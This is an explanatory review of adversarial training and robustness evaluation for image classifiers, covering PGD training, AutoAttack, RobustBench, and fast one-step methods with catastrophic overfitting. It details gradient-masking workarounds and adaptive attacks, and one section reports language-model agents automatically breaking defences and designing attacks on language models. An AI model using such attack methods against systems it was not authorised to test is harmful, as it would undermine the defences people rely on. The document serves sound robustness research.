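### Training on a stronger attack

Mądry and colleagues still generated adversarial examples against the network being trained, but they used a stronger attack. If an attack reliably finds close to the highest loss within the perturbation budget, then a network with low loss on the attack's examples also has low loss on every other perturbation the budget allows.

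The case for PGD as such an attack was experimental. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the many peaks that PGD reached from different starting points were nearly equal in height, so it seems not to matter much which one the attack reaches. The peaks were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the directions to them were nearly at right angles. Mądry and colleagues conceded that a much higher, isolated peak could exist, but argued that an attacker using gradients would have just as much trouble finding it. They compared this to cryptography, where systems only need to be secure against attackers with limited computing power.

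The random start also makes a dip in the loss around the image much less effective at hiding a harmful change from PGD. In the one-pixel sketch, a uniformly random start has a 7/16 chance of landing to the right of +1, and from there PGD climbs to +8. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD only once per image in each pass over the data, since the next pass would draw a new starting point. If the loss kept its shape, five passes would have about a 94% chance of finding the harmful change.

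They trained two sizes of CIFAR-10 network, one with layers ten times as wide as the other, and tested both with PGD-20 at 8/255:

| Training | Narrow, clean | Narrow, PGD-20 | Wide, clean | Wide, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 92.7% | 0.8% | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 87.4% | 0.0% | 90.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD-7 | 79.4% | 43.7% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The 45.8% accuracy has held up fairly well: when Qin and colleagues attacked the published network again, targeting each wrong class in turn, its accuracy was still 44.5%. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference. They found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking, and they broke six of those completely and one partially. PGD training was the only defence of its kind that they could not break, according to *Adversarial Logit Pairing*.

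Widening the network here added 7.9 points to clean accuracy but only 2.1 to robustness. Mądry and colleagues argued that a robust classifier needs more capacity because it has to separate the boxes of allowed changes around data points, not just the points themselves, which can require a much more complicated boundary. On MNIST, their smallest networks learned to classify digits when trained on clean images, but PGD training made them predict the same digit for every image.

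Their larger MNIST network did much better, keeping 89.3% accuracy under 100-step PGD with 20 restarts and a budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale. But MNIST is unusual in that more than 80% of the pixels in an average image are pure black or pure white. Tramèr and colleagues got similar robustness without adversarial training by rounding every pixel to black or white. When Mądry and colleagues inspected their network, they found that its first layer had become little more than a set of brightness thresholds, which would not help much on photographs.

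### PGD training on ImageNet

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow took PGD training to ImageNet in 2018. As *Adversarial Logit Pairing* describes, they spread the work over 53 machines with one graphics processor (GPU) each. Fifty supplied the gradients for each update and three served as spares, and training took about six days. The resulting network kept only 3.9% accuracy under their strongest white-box attacks, with budgets up to 16/255. (Their own addition, logit pairing, reached 27.9%, but a later evaluation with longer attacks put it at about zero.)

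Xie, Wu and colleagues had much more success in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018). They trained a 152-layer ResNet, a standard image classifier, only on adversarial images, each made with 30 PGD steps. Training took 52 hours on 128 GPUs, with batches of 4,096 images. The model kept 39.2% accuracy under a 2,000-step attack at 16/255.

They also added four denoising blocks to the network. They had noticed that a barely visible change to an image can produce a lot of noise in a network's intermediate feature maps, with strong responses in irrelevant parts of the picture. Each block replaces the value at every position with a weighted average over all positions, giving more weight to similar positions. A small learned layer processes the result, and the block adds it back to its input to preserve useful detail. The blocks raised accuracy under the 2,000-step attack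 to 42.6%, and clean accuracy from 62.3% to 65.3%. Blocks of the same size without the averaging helped less, so the extra parameters do not explain the whole gain.

However, most of the progress came from the training. Under a ten-step attack, the earlier logit-pairing network had scored 27.9%, while the plain ResNet-152 scored 52.5% and the denoising version 55.7%.

A denoising network also won a 2018 competition with a stricter rule than the 2017 contest's. An image counted only if the network classified it correctly under all 48 submitted attacks. The winner scored 50.6%, and the runner-up scored 40.8%. When Xie and colleagues applied the same rule to the 2017 winner, using only five attacks and a budget of 32, it scored 0.04%, while their plain PGD-trained ResNet-152 scored 43.1%.

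The white-box ImageNet figures come from attacks that had to make the network predict one randomly chosen class out of 1,000, which is much harder than causing any mistake. When Qin and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success for the attacker, accuracy fell below 8% for every network they tested at 16/255, including the denoising one. PGD training had made it much harder to force ImageNet networks to give a chosen answer, but an attacker allowed perturbations of this size could still nearly always cause an error.

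### The trouble with mixed batches

Xie and Yuille used the same training set-up and found that mixing clean and adversarial images lowered robust accuracy and made it depend far more on the number of PGD steps in training. Cutting the steps from 30 to 10 lowered accuracy under the 2,000-step attack from 20.9% to 3.2% for mixed batches, but only from 39.2% to 36.8% for adversarial images alone. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow had used 10 steps and mixed batches, which probably explains much of their low accuracy of 3.9%.

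Xie and Yuille blamed the averages that batch normalisation shares between clean and adversarial images, on the theory that the two kinds of image come from different distributions. Separate batch normalisation restored robustness, and so did group normalisation, which computes its averages within each image. With group normalisation, mixed training reached 39.0% accuracy under the 2,000-step attack and 67.5% on clean images, which was 5.2 points more than training on adversarial images alone achieved on clean images.

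But separate batch normalisation changes two things at once. Besides the averages, each batch-normalisation layer has a learned scale and shift, which it applies after normalising. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, separated them one at a time in mixed training on CIFAR-10:

| What the two kinds of image have separately | PGD-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
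|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.8% | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| Averages | 49.4% | 43.0% | 10.6% |
| Scale and shift | 51.0% | 44.6% | 23.4% |
| Both | 51.3% | 46.2% | 23.1% |

Using a separate scale and shift produced nearly all of the effect, especially at the larger budget. Zhang and colleagues also found that the averages for clean and adversarial images were close when computed with the same scale and shift. They concluded that the network faces two tasks, accuracy and robustness, rather than two kinds of data. That may be right for batch normalisation, but it does not obviously explain why group normalisation worked, since clean and adversarial images share a single scale and shift there.

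Whichever explanation is correct, fully shared normalisation (the top row of the table) looks about as good as the alternatives under PGD-10, but its accuracy falls to 7.0% under AutoAttack. Xie and Yuille thought mixed batches were safe at small budgets and on small datasets such as CIFAR-10, but the evidence for that predates AutoAttack.

### Deeper networks

Xie and Yuille also tested whether ImageNet networks were too small for adversarial training. They trained ResNets of increasing depth on adversarial images only. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy, while the same change in ordinary training added 0.5 points of clean accuracy. Ordinary training stopped benefiting much at around 200 layers, but robust accuracy was still rising at 638. The 638-layer network was also 6.1 points more accurate on clean images than the 152-layer one. Xie and Yuille took this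 as a sign that adversarial images are harder to fit, and that even networks considered very deep for ordinary classification are too small and underfit them.

Xie and Yuille also improved the 152-layer network without making it deeper. For the last ten passes of training, they switched batch normalisation to the running averages that the network uses at test time. This added 3.0 points without extra computation, compared with 3.4 from the denoising blocks.

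## How can a robustness figure be trusted?

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The bound can be very loose, as it was with PGD-10 on the CIFAR-10 network trained on mixed batches.

Certified methods instead give a lower bound on robustness by proving, image by image, that no allowed change can fool the model. Croce and colleagues left these bounds out of RobustBench because they are often far below the true value, especially for models that were not trained with certification in mind. That leaves attacks as the way to estimate robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that one successful attack can refute a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

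### The case of adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow's PGD-trained ImageNet network had kept only 3.9% accuracy under attack. They thought ordinary adversarial training left out some useful information. It teaches the network that a clean image and its altered version belong to the same class, but not that the two are more alike than any other two images in that class. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* adds a penalty for treating them differently:

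Loss = J + λ · (1/m) · Σ D( f(xᵢ), f(x̃ᵢ) )

J is the usual loss on a batch of clean and adversarial images, xᵢ is a clean image, x̃ᵢ is its adversarial version, and f gives the logits. D measures the distance between the two sets of logits, m is the number of pairs, and λ is the penalty's weight.

With this penalty, reported accuracy rose to 27.9%, the best white-box result on ImageNet at the time. The figure is the worst case over eight attacks, but none took more than ten steps, and all tried to make the model predict a particular wrong class.

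In hindsight, another experiment in the same paper looks like a warning. Kannan and colleagues also paired the logits of randomly chosen clean images, usually from different classes, without using any adversarial examples. To their surprise, this gave high measured robustness on two datasets of digits. They suspected that the penalty worked by making the logits smaller. It is hard to see why smaller logits alone would make the model harder to fool, but they could easily interfere with an attack.

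A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the released models. They raised the number of PGD steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100, and accuracy dropped significantly. Then they wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. At a budget of 16/255, the network gave the correct answer on 0.6% of images and the attacker's chosen answer on 98.6%. When any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, accuracy was 0.1%.

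Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images. Logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier and lowered the loss close to the original image. The attack needed more steps to get past this region, but it still succeeded. They noted that the method departed from the worst-case objective of Mądry and colleagues because it kept a loss on clean images and its training attack targeted a chosen wrong class instead of searching for the most damaging change.

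Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said that the figures in their paper came from different, unreleased models. The 0.6% therefore does not strictly refute the 27.9%, but it does show that the released models had almost no robustness and that an evaluation with too few steps could miss this.

### Signs of a weak test

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists several results that should make a researcher distrust an evaluation. With the lesson from logit pairing added, the main ones are:

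- Accuracy keeps falling as the attack takes more steps. A small drop is normal, but a continuing one means that the attack has not finished.
- A one-step attack does more damage than a multi-step one, which suggests that the multi-step attack is getting stuck.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one. The white-box attacker has strictly more information, so the gradients are probably misleading.
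- Random sampling within the budget finds fooling images that the gradient attack missed.
- Accuracy does not fall to zero as the budget grows. An unlimited budget is enough to beat any classifier, so any remaining accuracy is the attack's fault.

Researchers still use this checklist. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that PGD-100 lowers accuracy more than PGD-20 or FGSM on its models, and that the black-box part of AutoAttack is the weakest part, as it should be. Passing these checks is reassuring, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned that their list might not catch every case of masked gradients.

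### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that researchers could run a strong test without tuning it. Two of its four attacks are improved versions of PGD.

The results of ordinary PGD depend heavily on its fixed step size. Its loss also tends to level off after a few steps, so a large step count is weak evidence that the attack is strong. Croce and Hein's replacement, Auto-PGD, needs only the total number of steps. It starts with a step of twice the budget, which is enough to move a pixel value from one end of the allowed range to the other. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. It then continues from the best point so far. The attack therefore searches widely at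 first and more locally later.

The other change is to the loss. PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. Multiplying all the logits by a large number can cause this without changing any prediction. Suppose the logits for three classes are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. Its probability is about 87%, and the attack has a usable gradient. If the logits are 500, 300 and 100, the probability rounds to exactly 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and the gradient is zero, so the attack cannot make progress even though the network is no more robust.

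Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio loss avoids this problem:

DLR = − ( z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i ) / ( z_(1) − z_(3) )

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. With the larger logits it is −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100), which is also −0.5. In general, multiplying every logit by a positive number c puts a factor of c in both the numerator and the denominator, and the two cancel. Adding a constant to every logit changes nothing either, because the formula uses only differences. The loss is positive only when the network gives a wrong answer. (The scale of the logits matters again for hypersphere embedding, which sets features and class weights to length one.)

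Changing the loss lowered accuracy more than automating the step size did. Across 43 models, average accuracy was 54.8% under the best version of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy, 54.0% under Auto-PGD with the same loss, and 48.5% under Auto-PGD with the new loss.

AutoAttack runs these parts:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the logits-ratio loss, for 100 steps towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, that is every wrong class.
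- FAB, a boundary attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget. It also tries nine target classes.
- Square, a black-box attack that makes random changes and uses only the model's scores to decide which to keep. It submits up to 5,000 queries per image and needs no gradients, so masking them does not stop it.

The attacks run in turn, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones, and AutoAttack counts the images left at the end.

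The results below, from Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 tests with perturbations of about 8/255, show why testing against one attack is not enough. The defences tested include *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019), a 2019 model by Wang and Zhang, and k-winners-take-all, a defence by Xiao and colleagues that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

| Accuracy under | PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | *Controlling Neural Level Sets* | k-winners-take-all | Wang and Zhang |
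|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.8% | 79.7% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| Auto-PGD, logits ratio | 44.3% | 41.2% | 32.3% | 29.7% |
| FAB | 44.8% | 40.7% | 79.3% | 29.1% |
| Square | 53.1% | 48.0% | 20.4% | 66.8% |
| All four (AutoAttack) | 44.0% | 40.2% | 18.5% | 26.9% |
| Originally reported | 47.0% | 43.2% | 52.4% | 66.9% |

Auto-PGD with cross-entropy barely affects the level-sets model, and FAB has no effect on k-winners-take-all. Two of the attacks each leave Wang and Zhang's model with about 29% accuracy, but they fail on different images, so its accuracy against the combined attacks is lower.

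Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 models without random components. For 48 of them, the measured accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. The exception was Qin and colleagues' network, where AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of an evaluation that had used 180 restarts of PGD.

PGD-trained models held up much better than most. The accuracy under attack of Mądry and colleagues' network fell 3.0 points from the figure Croce and Hein list as reported, or less than two points from the 45.8% its creators measured with PGD-20. None of the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 in the comparison lost more than 4.6 points, and the leaders all used variations of adversarial training. On ImageNet, a PGD-trained network fell from 33.4% to 27.6% at 4/255. These drops are still large enough to erase many of the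 improvements that papers report, which are often only a point or two.

### What RobustBench adds

A standard attack does not help much if researchers run it with different models, budgets and images. RobustBench fixes those conditions, and its maintainers repeat each evaluation themselves instead of relying on the submitted figure. They also offer many of the models for download, so anyone with a new attack can try it on dozens of defences.

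RobustBench accepts only models on which AutoAttack is likely to work. The models must have generally nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Defences that break these rules tend to make attacks harder without making the model much more robust, though the rules could also exclude a good idea.

AutoAttack also prints a warning when Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the white-box attacks achieved. Croce and colleagues added this check because of k-winners-take-all, whose accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when they ran Square from 30 random starts instead of one. When an outside attack lowers a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard shows the lower figure in a separate column. The difference was tiny among the top CIFAR-10 entries in the original paper, where the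 leading model had 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the best known attack.

### The surveys of broken defences

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven of nine defences and found three ways a defence could spoil its gradients. Some defences included an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Others changed the image randomly, so the gradient varied between runs. A third group passed the image through so many repeated computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

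They found a way around each. For an operation without a gradient, the attacker runs the model normally but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the operation only cleans up the image, the attacker can often compute the gradient as if the operation did nothing. For randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. For long computations, the attacker rewrites the problem in different variables to avoid the unstable part. On their own, the six fully broken defences kept between 0% and 9% accuracy.

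PGD training kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031, in line with its original claim. Na and colleagues' cascade training, the other defence without masked gradients, relies mostly on one-step examples and kept 15% accuracy at half that budget.

By 2020, nearly every new defence came with an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen. Most added no robustness. The paper covers every defence the team initially picked, so the result doesn't come from selecting weak defences afterwards.

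Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than the original papers had, and relied only on known techniques. Researchers had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had maximised a loss that did not correspond to fooling the model, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. This can happen when a defence weakens the attack used in training, because the network then learns from weak examples.

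### Attacks since AutoAttack

AutoAttack often takes longer to run than the model took to train, according to Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. Some researchers therefore shorten it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, which makes its accuracies about half a point higher than those on RobustBench. This error is small, but it matters when comparing methods that are only half a point apart.

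Better attacks can save more time with less error. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, start Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and then switch to the logits-ratio loss. In their best version, a few early steps also push the image away from an unlikely class. On a large adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this version took 1,372 seconds and left 70.74% accuracy, while the targeted version of Auto-PGD took 9,897 seconds and left 70.73%. Running both attacks lowered accuracy only to 70.65%.

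The attack by Xie, Zheng and colleagues instead maximises the difference between the probability of the most likely wrong class and that of the correct class. It beat other single attacks on 29 leading RobustBench models. They also tested ImageNet models on a million new images, and the results differed significantly from those on the usual test set, a problem that a better attack would not fix.

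*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examines the rounding problem that the logits-ratio loss was meant to solve. It builds on a loss that divides the logits by the gap between the two largest before computing cross-entropy, so their original scale no longer matters.

Attacks have more room to improve on datasets with many classes, because AutoAttack targets only nine of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) chooses targets by estimating which classes are easiest to reach, instead of taking those with the highest scores. Its attack beat AutoAttack on several robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models and ran more than five times as fast. To compare attacks fairly, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) gives each the same number of computations and scores it by how close it comes to the smallest change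 with which any tested attack fooled the model.

For ordinary PGD-trained models on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack still seems close to the best available attack, but it can fail badly on an unusual design. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a defence that gives every real class a "dummy" twin. Training steers attacked images of cats into the dummy-cat class, which the model then reports as "cat". AutoAttack tries to make any other class score higher than "cat", and the easiest one to raise is the dummy, which doesn't change the reported answer. When Yu and colleagues attacked both classes at once, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 58.6% to 29.5%.

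*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to rank models by robustness without attacking them. The method computes one gradient per image and checks whether the pixels that most affect the model's output follow the edges in the picture. The idea is that robust models respond to the visible structure of an image, while weaker ones respond to scattered details. On unlabelled public images, the method agreed with attack-based tests on which of two models was more robust about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking 14 models took 18 seconds, while running AutoAttack on one large model took 5.4 hours. But the method doesn't measure robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest using it as a first screen before a full evaluation, which seems reasonable.

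### Attacks built by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which Tramèr co-wrote, tests whether language models can automate them. The team searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code and was left with 51 implementations that it could run. It added 24 defences from a self-study course, whose creators had rewritten them to be easy to analyse. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the perturbation budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy.

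With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent ran the defended model for 31 of the 51 real defences, obtained usable gradients for 22, carried out FGSM on 13 and extended it to PGD on 11. Gradients were a frequent obstacle. In one case, the agent replaced an awkward operation's gradient with one that added up the pixels, which technically worked but was useless for an attack. No language model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the language models kept calling functions that version did not contain. The attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

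In the final version of the paper, a few months later, Carlini and colleagues reported that their agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the course exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences. These models date from the first half of 2025, so the figures probably understate what agents can do now. However, a score of 100% may be impossible because some of the defences may work. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.1% accuracy on clean images and keeps 44.0% under AutoAttack, so by this standard it remains barely unbroken.

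Agents have since designed new attacks as well as applying known ones. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents whose new attack algorithms for language models outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and argues that such agents could provide a minimum test for any new defence.

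## How much computation does adversarial training take, and how far can it be cut?

PGD training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training. The best one-step methods now come within about half a point of PGD training on CIFAR-10 in less than half the time. These methods took several years to develop, mostly because one-step training tends to collapse without warning.

### Counting the passes

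A forward pass takes an image through the network, from pixels to logits. A backward pass goes from the loss back towards the pixels. At each layer it computes two gradients, one for that layer's weights and one that the layer below needs, and each takes about as much arithmetic as that layer's forward pass. An ordinary training update therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes.

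An attack step takes as much computation as 2 forward passes, because it needs a forward pass and the gradient for the pixels but not the gradients for the weights. Ten steps take 20, and updating the weights on the finished image takes the usual 3. The total is equivalent to 23 forward passes, or about 7.7 times the computation of an ordinary update.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that adversarial training takes nine times as much computation as standard training. Their recipe uses the TRADES loss, which compares the network's output on the clean image with its output on the altered one. By their count, the ten attack steps take 20 passes, and the attack needs 1 more to get the clean logits. The loss then takes 2 forward passes, one for each version of the image, and the backward pass through both counts as 4. The total is 27 passes, compared with 3 for standard training. Reusing the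 clean logits would save one pass. The count is right for TRADES but slightly high for plain PGD training.

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler rule, that training with K attack steps takes K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. This assumes that an attack step takes as much computation as a weight update. For seven steps, the rule gives a ratio of 8, and the finer count gives 5.7. The measured times were 5,418 minutes for PGD training and 780 for ordinary training, a ratio of 6.9.

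Measured times also depend on the hardware and the code. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports that training a small network took 2.34 hours with ten-step PGD and 0.57 hours without an attack, a ratio of only 4.1. In the same comparison, two one-step methods that need the same number of passes as each other took 0.58 and 0.86 hours.

### Free adversarial training

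Shafahi and colleagues wanted PGD-like robustness on ImageNet without a large GPU cluster. They noticed that the backward pass for a weight update also gives the gradient for the image if it is extended by one layer, to the pixels.

The difficulty is that each backward pass then allows only one attack step, after which the weights change. Shafahi and colleagues got around this by using each batch several times in a row:

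1. Add the current perturbation to the batch.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, which give gradients for both the weights and the pixels.
3. Update the weights, and move the perturbation by ε in the direction that raises the loss, clipping it to the budget.
4. Repeat this m times on the same batch, then move to the next batch and start from the perturbation left over from the previous one.

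Each image gets m attack steps per visit, although the weights shift slightly between them. To keep the total cost the same as for ordinary training, the program makes m times fewer passes over the dataset. The results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
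| Free, m = 10 | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

Free training with eight replays matched the robustness of PGD training in about a seventh of the time. On ImageNet, free training took about two days on four GPUs and produced a model with 40% accuracy under untargeted PGD attacks, which succeed if they cause any wrong answer.

### Fast adversarial training

Free training took about as long as ordinary training, but the ordinary training it was compared with took 13 hours. By then, entrants in DAWNBench, a speed competition, were training CIFAR-10 networks in minutes. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, set out to make adversarial training comparably fast.

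They asked why free training resisted PGD when one-step training did not, although both take full-sized FGSM steps. One difference is that free training starts each attack from a leftover perturbation instead of the clean image. They guessed that any non-zero start would do, and tried a random one:

δ = clip( η + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y)) )

Here η is random noise that moves each pixel value by up to ε either way, α is the step size, and the clipping keeps every value within the budget. An update needs one backward pass for the image and another for the weights, so Wong and colleagues count it as two ordinary updates. They tested several versions at a budget of 8/255, using 50-step PGD with ten restarts:

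| Start of the attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

Each run took about 12 minutes, and a shorter one reached 45% in 6 minutes. On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues reached 43% at 2/255 in 12 hours, compared with 50 hours for free training. Tramèr and colleagues had tried a random start years earlier, with smaller noise and a smaller step, but their networks did not withstand full-strength PGD.

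Much of the speed came from two techniques that Wong and colleagues borrowed from the competition entries: a learning rate that rises and then falls, which shortens training, and lower-precision arithmetic. With these, PGD-7 training took 69 minutes, compared with the 4,966 minutes they list for Mądry and colleagues' original network. The two networks had different architectures, so the techniques do not account for the whole difference. Switching from PGD-7 to a one-step attack then cut the time to about a sixth.

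The 69-minute PGD network kept 50.7% accuracy under attack, 4.6 points more than the best one-step network. Wong and colleagues say their method is "as effective as" PGD training, but their results support this only in comparison with the older PGD network.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Two versions in the table above ended with no robustness. Wong and colleagues found that such networks are robust at first but lose their robustness later in training, and they named this collapse catastrophic overfitting. Stopping training before the collapse preserves some robustness, and the version that started from the clean image kept a robust accuracy of 38.9% this way.

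Catastrophic overfitting produces no warning sign during training. When Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a CIFAR-10 network on plain FGSM examples, the network's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass over the data. Most of the fall took 75 batches, about a fifth of a pass. The network still classified FGSM examples correctly, and its clean accuracy rose.

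Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, took a collapsed network trained on FGSM steps of 8/255 and tested it with steps of different sizes. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, although a robust network should handle smaller changes more easily. The network had learned to classify images correctly at the distance of its training examples, but had become vulnerable at shorter distances. This is the same kind of dip in the loss that Tramèr and colleagues found ways around.

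*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation, and that the variety it adds is not crucial. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full 8 units. With a random start and a step of 10, each value ends up 2 to 8 units away, and the perturbation is on average about 89% as long as FGSM's in straight-line distance. The gradient predicts the loss better over a shorter distance, so the attack is less likely to overshoot a peak. With a step of 16, every value ends at the edge of the budget wherever it started, so the perturbation is as long as FGSM's. This is the version that collapsed in the table. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) likewise found that plain FGSM does not collapse with a step of 4/255.

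Shortening the perturbation is no longer enough at larger perturbation limits. At 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports 22.2% accuracy under a PGD attack for one-step training with a random start, compared with 30.7% for PGD-10 training.

### Remedies

N-FGSM draws its random start from a range wider than the perturbation budget and does not clip the result, so some pixel values move further than an attacker is allowed to move them. It still prevents the collapse, so keeping the perturbation short is probably not the only way to do so. N-FGSM takes no more computation than an ordinary random start.

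Gradient alignment addresses the problem more directly. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* adds a penalty when the gradients at the clean image and at a random nearby point have different directions. If the directions match, the loss is nearly linear and one step is enough to find a damaging change. Training is slow, however, because it has to take the gradient of a gradient. In one recent comparison on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it took longer than PGD training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, also saw the method collapse in all three of their runs at 16/255.

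Other methods aim to start the attack from a better point than random noise. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) introduces FGSM-PGI, which stores the perturbation found for each training image and starts the next attack on that image from there. The attack builds up over many passes through the data, with only one step per pass. However, storing a perturbation for every image takes memory. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, measured 18.6 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.6 GB for a random start. A related method, FGSM-UAP, avoids this by storing a few perturbations that work on many images.

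A fourth approach leaves the attack alone and changes the loss. You and Lee use the fact that cross-entropy, as a function of the logits, never curves by more than a known amount. This gives an upper limit on the loss under attack:

L(f(x + δ)) ≤ L(f(x)) + (f(x + δ) − f(x)) · ∇L + ¼ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

In this formula, f gives the logits and ∇L is the gradient of the clean loss with respect to them. Training on the right-hand side rewards the network for classifying the clean image correctly and for changing its logits as little as possible under attack. With this loss, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 45.2% to 47.0% for N-FGSM and from 48.3% to 49.9% for PGD-10 training.

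The last term resembles adversarial logit pairing, so the attack used to test it deserves a close look. The new loss raised FGSM-PGI's accuracy by 0.7 points under 50-step PGD but did not improve it under AutoAttack. It lowered the AutoAttack accuracy of Wong and colleagues' random-start method by almost five points. According to You and Lee, smoothing the loss around poor adversarial examples may do more harm than good.

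### What causes the collapse?

To see how the weights change during the collapse, Pan trained on plain FGSM examples and, every 100 batches, saved both the current weights and a running average of the weights over recent updates. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% with the current weights but stayed between 44% and 46% with the averaged weights.

Pan then measured the network at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. On this account, the weights drift through a region where the training loss is nearly flat, so training does not push them back.

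The proposed remedy for collapse is to check accuracy under PGD-10 after each pass over the data and reset the weights to their average if accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best. Pan applied this to a new one-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs. With the reset, none of the four runs collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack.

The evidence for the reset is limited because it took effect in only one of the four runs. Another run had collapsed without the safeguard and survived with it, but no reset took place, so the difference must be due to chance. Pan notes that merely adding measurements to the code can change which runs collapse. In the run that needed the reset, the timing was critical. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, the reset happened one pass later and the final accuracy was 7.9%.

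The theory also assumes that the drift is random, so that averaging cancels it. But Pan measured the drift on plain FGSM training, which Pan concedes drifts in a consistent direction and eventually shifts the average too. Resetting the weights also did little for plain FGSM, leaving its accuracy at 38.3% under AutoAttack.

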